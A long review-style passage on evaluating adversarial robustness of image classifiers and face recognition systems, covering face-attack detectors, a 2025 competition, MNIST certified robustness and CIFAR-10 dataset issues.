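Researchers who need mugshots now tend to choose MORPH, which is much larger than MEDS-II. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, used a version with 91,521 pictures of 17,674 men. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a study of police lineups, used only people with at least six pictures in MORPH. MEDS-II has only 48 people with six or more frontal or near-frontal images. Neither study tested adversarial attacks.

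Researchers still use Multi-PIE to study pose. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) used it alongside LFW and two other datasets because it allows a more detailed test of faces at different angles. That study did not attack the models, but a tester could reuse this kind of comparison by altering one picture in each pair and measuring the change in GAR at each angle.

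## Do defences built on one face dataset hold up on another?

A defence that works on one face dataset often loses accuracy on another, and the loss varies with the network, the attack and the kind of photograph. Goswami and colleagues trained a detector on Multi-PIE that classified almost every PaSC picture correctly but misclassified about one in seven from MEDS-II. A detector trained on LFW failed on CelebA-HQ. In a 2025 competition, teams trained their systems on CelebA and LFW and the organisers tested them on visa-style photographs, but most of the attacks also changed.

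### Detecting altered faces from a network's hidden layers

A deep network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, its responses. Goswami and colleagues expected altered faces to produce unusual responses in the layers between the input and the final embedding. They built their detector in four steps:

1. They ran 40,000 frontal Multi-PIE pictures through a network and averaged the responses of each layer.
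2. For every other picture, they measured how far each layer's responses were from these averages. VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each picture gets 20 distances.
3. They computed the distances for 10,000 unaltered Multi-PIE pictures and 10,000 altered ones, with 2,000 for each of their five changes (grids, flipped bits and three masks).
4. They trained a support vector machine (SVM) on the distances. An SVM finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin.

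The distance for one layer is

d = Σₖ |rₖ − mₖ| / (|rₖ| + |mₖ|)

where rₖ is the layer's k-th response to the picture and mₖ is the average of that response over the 40,000 pictures. A response of 3 with an average of 1 adds 2/4 = 0.5 to the distance, and so does a response of 0.03 with an average of 0.01. Weak responses therefore count as much as strong ones.

Half of the pictures in each test were altered, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the detector's accuracy when it used the layers of VGG-Face and of LightCNN:

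| Change | VGG-Face, MEDS-II | VGG-Face, PaSC | LightCNN, MEDS-II | LightCNN, PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 84.4% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 89.7% |
| Flipped bits | 85.4% | 99.8% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Forehead and brows hidden | 84.4% | 99.8% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Eyes hidden | 86.0% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Beard-like mask | 86.8% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 89.5% |

Goswami and colleagues also tried a smaller VGG-Face detector that used only the six most useful distances. Its accuracy averaged 81.7% on MEDS-II and 96.9% on PaSC. With only the best distance, accuracy was still 79.3% and 95.8%, so one layer holds most of the useful information.

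They attribute the lower accuracy on MEDS-II partly to false alarms on very bright or dark faces, which are more common in MEDS-II than in PaSC. The VGG-Face results fit this explanation, because false alarms on clean pictures would lower accuracy by a similar amount for all five changes. If false alarms caused the whole loss, the detector misclassified about 29% of the clean MEDS-II pictures.

With LightCNN, though, the detector was more accurate on MEDS-II than on PaSC for all three masks, and its false alarm rate on MEDS-II can't have exceeded about 16%. The lighting is the same for both networks, so VGG-Face's layers are probably more sensitive to it. Lighting also can't explain why the detector's accuracy with LightCNN was only 68.4% on grids. The detector made few errors on the other four changes, so it must have missed roughly half or more of the pictures with grids.

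Goswami and colleagues tested the detector only on MEDS-II and PaSC, so it is unclear how much accuracy it lost in the move from Multi-PIE. On both datasets it outperformed two earlier detectors that the team trained on the same data. Its smallest lead, just over three percentage points, was on MEDS-II images altered by DeepFool. The team suggests that DeepFool's tiny changes are harder to detect in high-quality images, but they hardly affected recognition on MEDS-II, so missing an altered image would have done little harm.

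### Repairing a face by switching off filters

Once the detector has flagged a picture, the system can reject it or try to recognise the face anyway. Goswami and colleagues chose to repair the network's processing with a method they call selective dropout. Each layer contains many filters, which are small pattern detectors. Using 10,000 altered Multi-PIE pictures and their originals, they added up how much each filter's response changed:

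score of a filter = Σ ‖response to the altered picture − response to the original‖

In the layers with the highest total scores, they switched off the most affected filters by setting their weights to zero. They also smoothed each flagged picture with a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value of the 5 × 5 block around it. The table gives the genuine accept rate (GAR) at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1%, as in their recognition tests.

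| Network and dataset | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, MEDS-II | 89.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS-II | 78.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3% | 14.6% | 24.8% |

The repair recovered between 21% and 41% of the lost GAR in all four cases. Filters chosen on Multi-PIE are therefore of some use on other photographs, but most of the loss remained.

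The median filter may account for much of the defence's effect. A black line one pixel wide usually covers about five of the 25 pixels in a block, too few to change the median much, so the filter should remove most grids and many flipped bits on its own. The published results are for the two measures combined.

### Universal perturbations and the search for a general detector

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture to mislead a network. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?*, argue that such patterns are easy to detect without looking inside the network. Their detector is an SVM trained on pixel values or on principal components, which summarise a picture by its position along the directions in which the training pictures vary most. Vakhshiteh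 and colleagues report that the tests covered two kinds of universal attack and four networks on MEDS, PaSC and Multi-PIE, and that this simple detector had higher detection rates than more complex ones.

A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the SVM multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the picture, v the pattern and w the list of weights, the score of an altered picture is

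w · (x + v) = w · x + w · v

The pattern shifts every picture's score by the same amount, w · v. An attack that computes a new change for each picture does not produce this constant shift.

The same calculation shows how a change of dataset could break the detector. Suppose clean pictures in the training set score about 2, the pattern adds 3, and the SVM puts the boundary at 3.5. If the clean pictures in another dataset are brighter and score about 4, the detector flags all of them. The pattern would still add 3, so moving the boundary would solve the problem, but only if the operator has some clean pictures from the new source.

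The same research group later built *DAMAD* (Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues, 2022), a detector intended to work across datasets, attacks and networks. It combines an autoencoder's compressed code for each image with texture statistics from a convolutional network's responses. They tested it on nearly 250,000 original and altered images from Multi-PIE, MEDS, PaSC, ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Some tests used a different dataset, attack or network from the one used in training. They report that DAMAD compared well with recent detectors.

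The doctoral thesis *Panoptic defenses for secure computer vision* (Agarwal, 2020) describes the group's detectors as the first to be independent of all three. An average over six datasets this different is weak support for such a strong claim. Moving from one set of faces to another is a smaller change than moving from digits to faces, so each pair of training and test sets needs its own result.

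### What happens when only the attack changes?

A tester needs to know how much of a loss comes from the attack before working out how much comes from the images. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained one network on CelebA-HQ faces altered by a single attack, then tested it on CelebA-HQ faces altered by other attacks. Every pixel-noise attack was limited to 5 grey levels. DIM and TIM are iterative attacks designed to transfer well between models, and Adv-Makeup uses a generator to add makeup meant to mislead face recognition.

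| Attack in the test | Detected after training on single-step attack | Detected after training on projected gradient descent | Detected after training on DIM | Detected after training on TIM | Detected after training on Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | 100% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 85.8% | 19.9% |
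| DIM | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 79.5% | 19.5% |
| TIM | 49.2% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 93.2% | 23.2% |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% |

A detector can therefore go from catching nearly all altered photographs to missing most of them, even when the photographs come from the same source. Its success also depends on the size of the change. A detector trained on single-step changes of up to 5 grey levels caught 99.7% of new ones at 5 grey levels, but 54.3% at 3 and 9.2% at 2. A change of 2 grey levels was typically enough for Yang and colleagues to dodge an undefended model on LFW.

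Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, extended the idea of measuring distances in hidden layers. They used VGGFace2 pictures of 500 people and a network with 16 blocks of layers. At the end of each block, they measured how far the network's response to a picture was from a typical response for each person, giving 8,000 distances per picture. They trained detectors on attacks that mislead a classifier, then tested them on attacks that change the embedding, which are far more effective against face verification.

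Massoli and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random altered picture a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best detector reached 0.98 on embedding attacks aimed at a particular person, but only 0.70 when any wrong identity counted as success. They suggest that the second kind of attack stops at the nearest wrong identity, so the altered picture stays closer to normal faces.

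The attacker's goal mattered more than whether the detector had been trained on the attack. Training included Carlini and Wagner's attack, yet the best AUC against it was only 0.62 when any wrong identity counted as a success. So the main problem was probably not that some attacks were new to the detector.

### A detector trained only on real faces

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on particular attacks by using none in training. They alter half of the real faces with artificial noise, label them "adversarial", and train a network to separate them from the untouched half. There are three kinds of noise:

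- random changes to single pixels, up to 5 grey levels
- random changes to whole blocks of neighbouring pixels, with the same limit
- small patches of gradually changing colour around the eyes, nose tip and mouth, to imitate the traces of attacks made with a generator.

The network divides the face into a 7 × 7 grid and scores each area. The most suspicious area decides the result, so a small patch of false makeup can't disappear in an average over a mostly normal face. Wang and colleagues also create artificial outliers among the network's internal descriptions of real faces and train it to treat them as abnormal, which narrows the range of descriptions it accepts as real.

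On LFW, the detector's AUC was at least 0.997 for all eight gradient-based attacks. On CelebA-HQ, it ranged from 0.917 to 0.997 for the same attacks. It was 0.966 there for Adv-Makeup and 0.897 for AMT-GAN, a makeup tool designed to protect privacy. The three kinds of noise complement each other. For TIM on CelebA-HQ, the AUC was 0.645 with only pixel noise and 0.989 with only block noise.

These results are for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on LFW fails on altered CelebA-HQ faces. Their training procedure also did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is why they call the method independent of the dataset, but each trained detector still depends on the data it was trained on. A user with a new kind of photograph will probably need to train a new detector, although this requires only clean pictures.

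The failure is unsurprising because the detector learns to distinguish added noise from the normal texture of its training photographs, and LFW's news photographs differ in texture from the computer-enhanced faces in CelebA-HQ. A noisy camera might cause false alarms for the same reason.

The attacks were also weak. With a limit of 5 grey levels, the attacks that Wang and colleagues measured fooled ArcFace at most 1.7% of the time, although more steps may have made them slightly more successful in the main tests. Yang and colleagues dodged an ArcFace model with much smaller changes. The high AUC therefore shows that the detector can spot this mostly harmless noise, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would spot small changes optimised by a better attack.

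In a follow-up with the same lead author, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the hand-designed noise with variations on real adversarial noise. They measure the average and spread of the noise from one common attack, vary both at random during training, and add the result only to selected parts of each picture. The AUC was 0.989 for TIPIM, a gradient-based attack, on LFW faces and 0.922 for AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ. It was above 0.999 for adversarial stickers, glasses and masks.

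The comparison also casts doubt on the near-perfect results of 2023. The older detector had an AUC of 1.00 against TIPIM on LFW with a limit of 5 grey levels, but 0.926 in the newer tests with a limit of 4. Other settings may also have differed. Neither test included an attacker who tried to fool the detector. When Wang and colleagues tested such an attacker on CIFAR-10, the newer detector's AUC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.91.

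### The 2025 competition: detectors on visa-style photographs

The most direct test on new photographs was a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). The organisers gave teams clean CelebA and LFW pictures and versions altered by ten attacks. One track was for detectors of altered pictures, and the other was for recognition models that should keep working on them. The organisers computed the gradient-based attacks on a public ArcFace model rather than on the teams' systems, so these are transfer attacks.

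The final test used a private set of good-quality photographs similar to visa application photos, with 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs. Two of its four attacks were the grids and flipped bits from Goswami and colleagues' work. The other two were SI-FGSM, which combines gradients from several scaled copies of the picture, and PI-FGSM, which concentrates the noise in small patches.

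Tremoço and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen, but one of them, PI-FGSM, is also among the ten training attacks. Elsewhere in the article they count three unseen attacks, which matches the lists.

| Detector | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
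| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

BioLab won with a small network trained to identify which of the ten attacks had altered a picture. The team added up the ten scores to decide whether a picture was clean. BioLab's second entry used the same design with a different amount of training and a different threshold. Its AUC was almost the same, but it flagged nearly five times as many clean pictures. An AUC of 0.9992 means that some threshold would have kept both error rates below 3%, so the extra false alarms came from the choice of threshold rather than from how the network ranked the pictures. In practice, an operator has to choose the threshold before knowing how new photographs will affect the scores.

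Grids were the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.773 on them, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. The best detectors were almost perfect on the other three attacks. Team-Roma gave its network several processed versions of each picture, such as compressed and grey copies. This may have helped keep false alarms low, but it did not make the network reliable at detecting the grids' black lines.

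### The 2025 competition: recognition under attack

Team-Roma won the recognition track with a FaceNet model and a slight Gaussian blur, a defence that had also worked well on TALFW. On clean photographs its equal error rate (EER) was 4.11%, compared with 12.90% for the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries and 39.24% for SaeidUCC. The defences don't explain all of this gap. Tremoço and colleagues write that all models were trained only on the supplied data, but they also report that the winning model had been trained on CASIA-WebFace.

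| Attack | Team-Roma, attack success | Team-Roma, EER | Gradient Ascent, attack success | SaeidUCC, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grids | 71.09% | 24.17% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, flipped bits | 81.75% | 22.89% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 11.68% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 6.46% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 7.09% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
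| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 4.48% | 10.86% | 47.08% |

Blur worked well against SI-FGSM but poorly against flipped bits, which don't depend on gradients. Gradient Ascent used a more elaborate defence, a network that restores the picture before recognition. Flipped bits defeated it almost every time. The best detectors almost perfectly caught a change that made recognition systems fail, which is a good argument for using both.

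The EER can also greatly understate how often attacks succeed. In the row for flipped bits, Team-Roma's system failed on 81.75% of the attacked pairs, but its EER was only 22.89%. Unlike the EER, the success rate presumably uses a threshold fixed before the attack. The competition ranked systems by (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate), so the EER counted as much as the success rate, although the success rate is the more practical measure.

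SaeidUCC's system used adversarial training and had the lowest success rate on grids, but this is poor evidence for the defence. With an EER of 39.24%, it made so many mistakes on clean pairs that most of its failures under attack may have had other causes.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is easier than impersonation for every team. Their figures support this for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent, but SaeidUCC's system did worse against impersonation than against dodging with both attacks that allow a comparison.

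The larger difficulty is that the photographs and most of the attacks both changed between training and the final test, so either change could explain a worse result. The best detectors still found PI-FGSM, a familiar attack, almost every time in the new photographs, so new photographs alone did not stop them from recognising it. False alarms on clean pictures involve no attack, so the rates of 15% and 17% are the best sign of trouble with the photographs themselves, but there are no false alarm rates on unused CelebA and LFW pictures to compare them with. Testing every system with the ten training attacks on the visa photographs, and with grids and flipped bits on unused LFW pictures, would separate the two effects.

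## What does a robustness score on MNIST show?

A high robustness score on MNIST shows that a network withstands small changes to digits that are almost purely black and white. This is much easier than with photographs, because rounding each of a digit's pixels to black or white removes most of the attack. Some of the highest-scoring networks also ignore changes that people can see. MNIST remains useful mainly for proofs of robustness, which take far longer on larger images.

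### Digits from two groups of writers

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced each MNIST digit back to its writer. NIST had collected digits from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees for training and from 500 high school students for testing, and the students' digits were harder to recognise. LeCun and colleagues wanted MNIST's training and test sets to resemble each other, so they took about half of each set from the employees and half from the students. They scaled every digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, then placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28 × 28 pixel image.

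MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its creators prepared another 50,000 test images but never distributed them, and they were lost. Yadav and Bottou recovered these images in a dataset called QMNIST by rebuilding the lost processing program. They adjusted the program until its output matched the known training images, usually to within one grey level out of 255 at every pixel.

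Researchers can use the recovered digits to check whether 25 years of reuse have made the official test set too easy. A small network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Published error rates are therefore probably a little too low, but Yadav and Bottou found that the ranking of methods mostly holds.

The order of the test images also affects scores measured on only part of the set. The first 5,001 come from students, and the other 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees, whose neat digits cause few errors. A tester who attacks only the first 1,000 images to save time therefore gets a harder sample than the full test set.

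### Why rounding removes most of an attack

On the 0 to 1 scale, the background of a digit is 0 and the middle of a stroke is 1. The usual L∞ budget is 0.3. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel at 0.5 before the network receives the image:

| Pixel | Original value | Rounded original | After the attack | Rounded after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middle of a stroke | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
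| Grey edge of a stroke | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Rounding restores the first two pixels, so the attacker can change the network's input only at grey pixels like the third. MNIST has few of these. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A budget of 0.3 can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 rounded pixels. When the pixels were rounded before entering an ordinary network, an iterative attack caused errors on at most 11.4% of digits.

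That figure probably overstates how much rounding helps. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a similar network against a wider range of attacks, and its accuracy fell to 64%. Rounding hinders gradient attacks because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Schott and colleagues worked around this by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent, much as Athalye and colleagues did with Defense-GAN. The 64% accuracy is still far above the 0% of their undefended network.

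In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed thresholds. With no other change to its design or training, the network came close to the best robustness then known for a budget of 0.1. The same idea made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are neither black nor white.

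### A network that learned its own thresholds

Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that adversarial training could produce high robust accuracy on MNIST. Their ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack with a budget of 0.3. A network trained on examples from a 40-step attack classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 93.2% after one run of a 40-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

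When they inspected this network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it computed

max(αx − β, 0)

for every pixel x, where α and β are constants that the network had learned. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, a background pixel gives 0 both before the attack and after the attacker raises it to 0.3. Adversarial training had led the network to a threshold without anyone building one in.

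The thresholds alone did not make the network robust. Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple attack made it misclassify every test image. One possible reason is that this kind of filter protects only dark pixels. With the constants above, lowering a stroke pixel from 1 to 0.7 still reduces the filter's output from 0.6 to 0.3, so later layers must be robust to that change.

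### Strong in one norm, weak in others

Schott and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' network using the L∞, L2 and L0 norms. The L0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes, by any amount. For each model, they recorded the smallest change to each digit that fooled the model in any of their attacks. The table gives the median of these changes, at which accuracy falls to 50%, followed by accuracy under a fixed limit on the size of the change.

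| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞: median change; accuracy at 0.3 | L2: median change; accuracy at 1.5 | L0: median change; accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9 pixels; 19% |
| Network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11 pixels; 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4 pixels; 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22 pixels; 78% |
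| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36 pixels; 82% |

Adversarial training in L∞ gave little protection in L2 and made the network easier to fool than an ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. Even in L∞, the median change needed to fool it was no larger than for a network with simple rounding. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped from 88% at a budget of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, just beyond the limit it had trained for. At a budget of 0.35, ABS with rounding would have ranked first by a wide margin.

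ABS stands for analysis by synthesis, and it is Schott and colleagues' own model. It has a separate generator for each of the ten digits and checks which one can best reproduce the image. Leaving out constants, the score for digit c is

score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ]

Here x is the image, G_c(z) is the picture that the generator for digit c makes from a short list of numbers z, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and K(z) penalizes unusual lists. For each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Unlike Defense-GAN, it does not pass the matching picture to an ordinary classifier, which an attacker could still fool.

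Many of the changes that fooled ABS made a digit look partly like another one, so people could make sense of the errors. But the evidence for its robustness is weaker than the table suggests, because its search blocks ordinary gradients. Hidden gradients had already made Mądry and colleagues' network look more robust than it was. Its accuracy was 88% under an iterative L2 attack but 37% under an attack that uses only the network's answers. Schott and colleagues ran several attacks of the latter kind on ABS and designed another specifically for it. However, the change they could prove harmless averaged only 0.69 in L2, far below the median of 2.3 that their attacks needed. In a first trial on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of the images correctly.

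### When people read a different digit

Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same for every change within the budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, this is often false. An attacker can draw a missing stroke in faint grey or fade an existing one, and people may then read a different digit. A network that rounds its input removes the faint stroke and still gives the old answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates this with a simple model that uses rounding. The model withstands L∞ changes of up to about 0.5, but it gives the same answer to pairs of images that people label differently.

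In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changed the test digit to look as much like that image as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels for that image were the same new digit.

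| L∞ budget | Success rate of the program | Success rate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People rarely disagreed about clean digits. All of them gave the same answer on 98 of 100, so ordinary confusion can't explain the results.

These success rates imply a limit on how high a robustness score should be. If people change their reading of 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3, a network that always classified digits as people do would change its answer on those digits too. The usual count would treat each change as an error, so the network's robust accuracy could be at most 79%. Because the estimate comes from only 100 digits, the true limit could be about eight points higher or lower, but a score above 90% still means that the network keeps the same answer for some digits that people read differently after the change.

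Tramèr and colleagues then took the images made by their program that had changed people's answers and checked how often each network agreed with the new reading:

| Model | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0% | 16% |
| ABS with rounding | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network did best, although it too missed most of the changes at 0.3. Each column covers a few dozen images at most, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the ranking is consistent with a second experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues found that networks agreed with people less as they were trained against larger L∞ changes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training improved agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

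A correct proof of robustness can guarantee that a network keeps an image's original label even where people read another digit. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

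### Results that depend on MNIST

Detectors can also rely on features peculiar to MNIST. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten published methods and found several that seemed to work on MNIST but were of little or no use on CIFAR-10. One detector relied on the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly 0 in clean MNIST digits and which typical attacks make slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border, and the method found no difference between clean and altered images there.

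Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to test every defence on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable choice at the time and expected that better defences would need to be tested on harder datasets, such as ImageNet. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 can differ widely even for a detector that works to some extent on both. The detector in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean MNIST digits and 20.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The paper attributes the higher rate to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly and gave unstable answers on many of them.

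A network with a high robustness score on MNIST may still fail on other changes to MNIST digits. In the tests of *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating digits by 20 degrees before an attack at 0.3 lowered the accuracy of both the network with rounding and Mądry and colleagues' network to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well lowered both below 50%. Rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of digits. *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted digits, also reveals failures that ordinary adversarial tests miss.

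### What MNIST is still good for

*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) uses MNIST because a personal computer can train the networks, and because high clean accuracy is so easy to reach that the researcher can concentrate on the defence. It also suits teaching for the same reasons. A student can train a network, attack it and inspect every altered pixel in one sitting.

Researchers now use MNIST mainly for verification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter a network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof.

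One common method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could take under attack. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a background pixel and b is a stroke pixel. With a budget of 0.3, a lies between 0 and 0.3 and b lies between 0.7 and 1, so the result lies between −1 and −0.1. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do, this unit's output is zero whatever the attacker does. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so researchers train the network to keep them narrow.

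*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of training, reports these results on MNIST:

| L∞ budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adversarial training | 99.47% | About 0% | 98.97% |
| 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |

The 0% for adversarial training comes from a time limit. The verifier did not finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the network may well be robust. For the IBP network at 0.3, the true robust accuracy must lie between 93.80% and 94.30%, so only 50 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. Its certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy Mądry and colleagues' network kept under attack, but also well above the limit of about 79% implied by the human study.

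*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that IBP and two newer methods based on it, SABR and MTL-IBP, perform almost equally well on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3 when properly tuned. It suggests that IBP-based training has probably reached its best possible result there.

Even on images this small, some verifiers are very slow. One verifier in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) took about 35 minutes to rule out a single wrong digit. Ruling out all nine would take over five hours per image, or about six years for the whole test set on one server. The score also depends on the verifier. At a budget of 0.1, a faster verifier certified 88% for a network whose training suited it and 42% for a network trained for a different verification method. The lower score may reflect a poor match between the verifier and the training rather than a weaker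 network.

Researchers who develop verifiers therefore often test on a few hundred digits. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses 300 and reports gains of 0.67 to 1.67 percentage points over an established verifier at a budget of 0.2, or two to five more digits proved robust. The comparison is fair because both verifiers worked on the same networks and images, but it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

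Other papers from 2026 use MNIST as one test among several. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* train certified networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* uses MNIST to study proofs that hold for the rounded arithmetic of real computers. *BernBRS* tests a new type of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs.

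*BernBRS* also shows how test images can influence training. For one of its two kinds of network, the program adjusts the training budget after each pass through the data, based on certified accuracy on the first 2,000 test images. For both kinds, it keeps the eligible version with the best test accuracy. The final scores are therefore likely to be slightly too high. On MNIST, the 50,000 digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered would provide a fresh test.

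## What does a robustness score on CIFAR-10 show?

A robustness score on CIFAR-10 usually means robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best score rose from 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018 to 73.7% in 2024, and that was still the highest on the main leaderboard in April 2026. A perfect score is probably unattainable, because some attacked images no longer show the object their label names.

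### Ten kinds of object and a withdrawn source

CIFAR-10's ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky provides 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes don't overlap. "Truck" includes only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither "truck" nor "automobile".

According to the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021), the dataset was originally meant, in 2009, for evaluating generative models, and its labels are more reliable than those of its source, 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University had built that source automatically by sending about 75,000 terms from the WordNet dictionary to image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels.

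Its creators withdrew Tiny Images in mid-2020 and asked other researchers to delete their copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* describes racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures taken without consent. The Next Web (2020) quotes the creators' explanation that the collection is too large, and the images too small, to check reliably by hand. CIFAR-10 is still available, although the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository warns that it may contain sensitive information too. The withdrawal also makes CIFAR-10's flaws harder to correct, since Tiny Images was the obvious place to find replacement pictures.

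### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 275 CIFAR-10 test images whose labels looked doubtful. Five crowd workers then judged each image, and it counted as mislabelled if fewer than three agreed with the original label. This happened for 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set. A majority agreed on the program's alternative label for only 18 of them, so many of the others are probably just hard to recognise.

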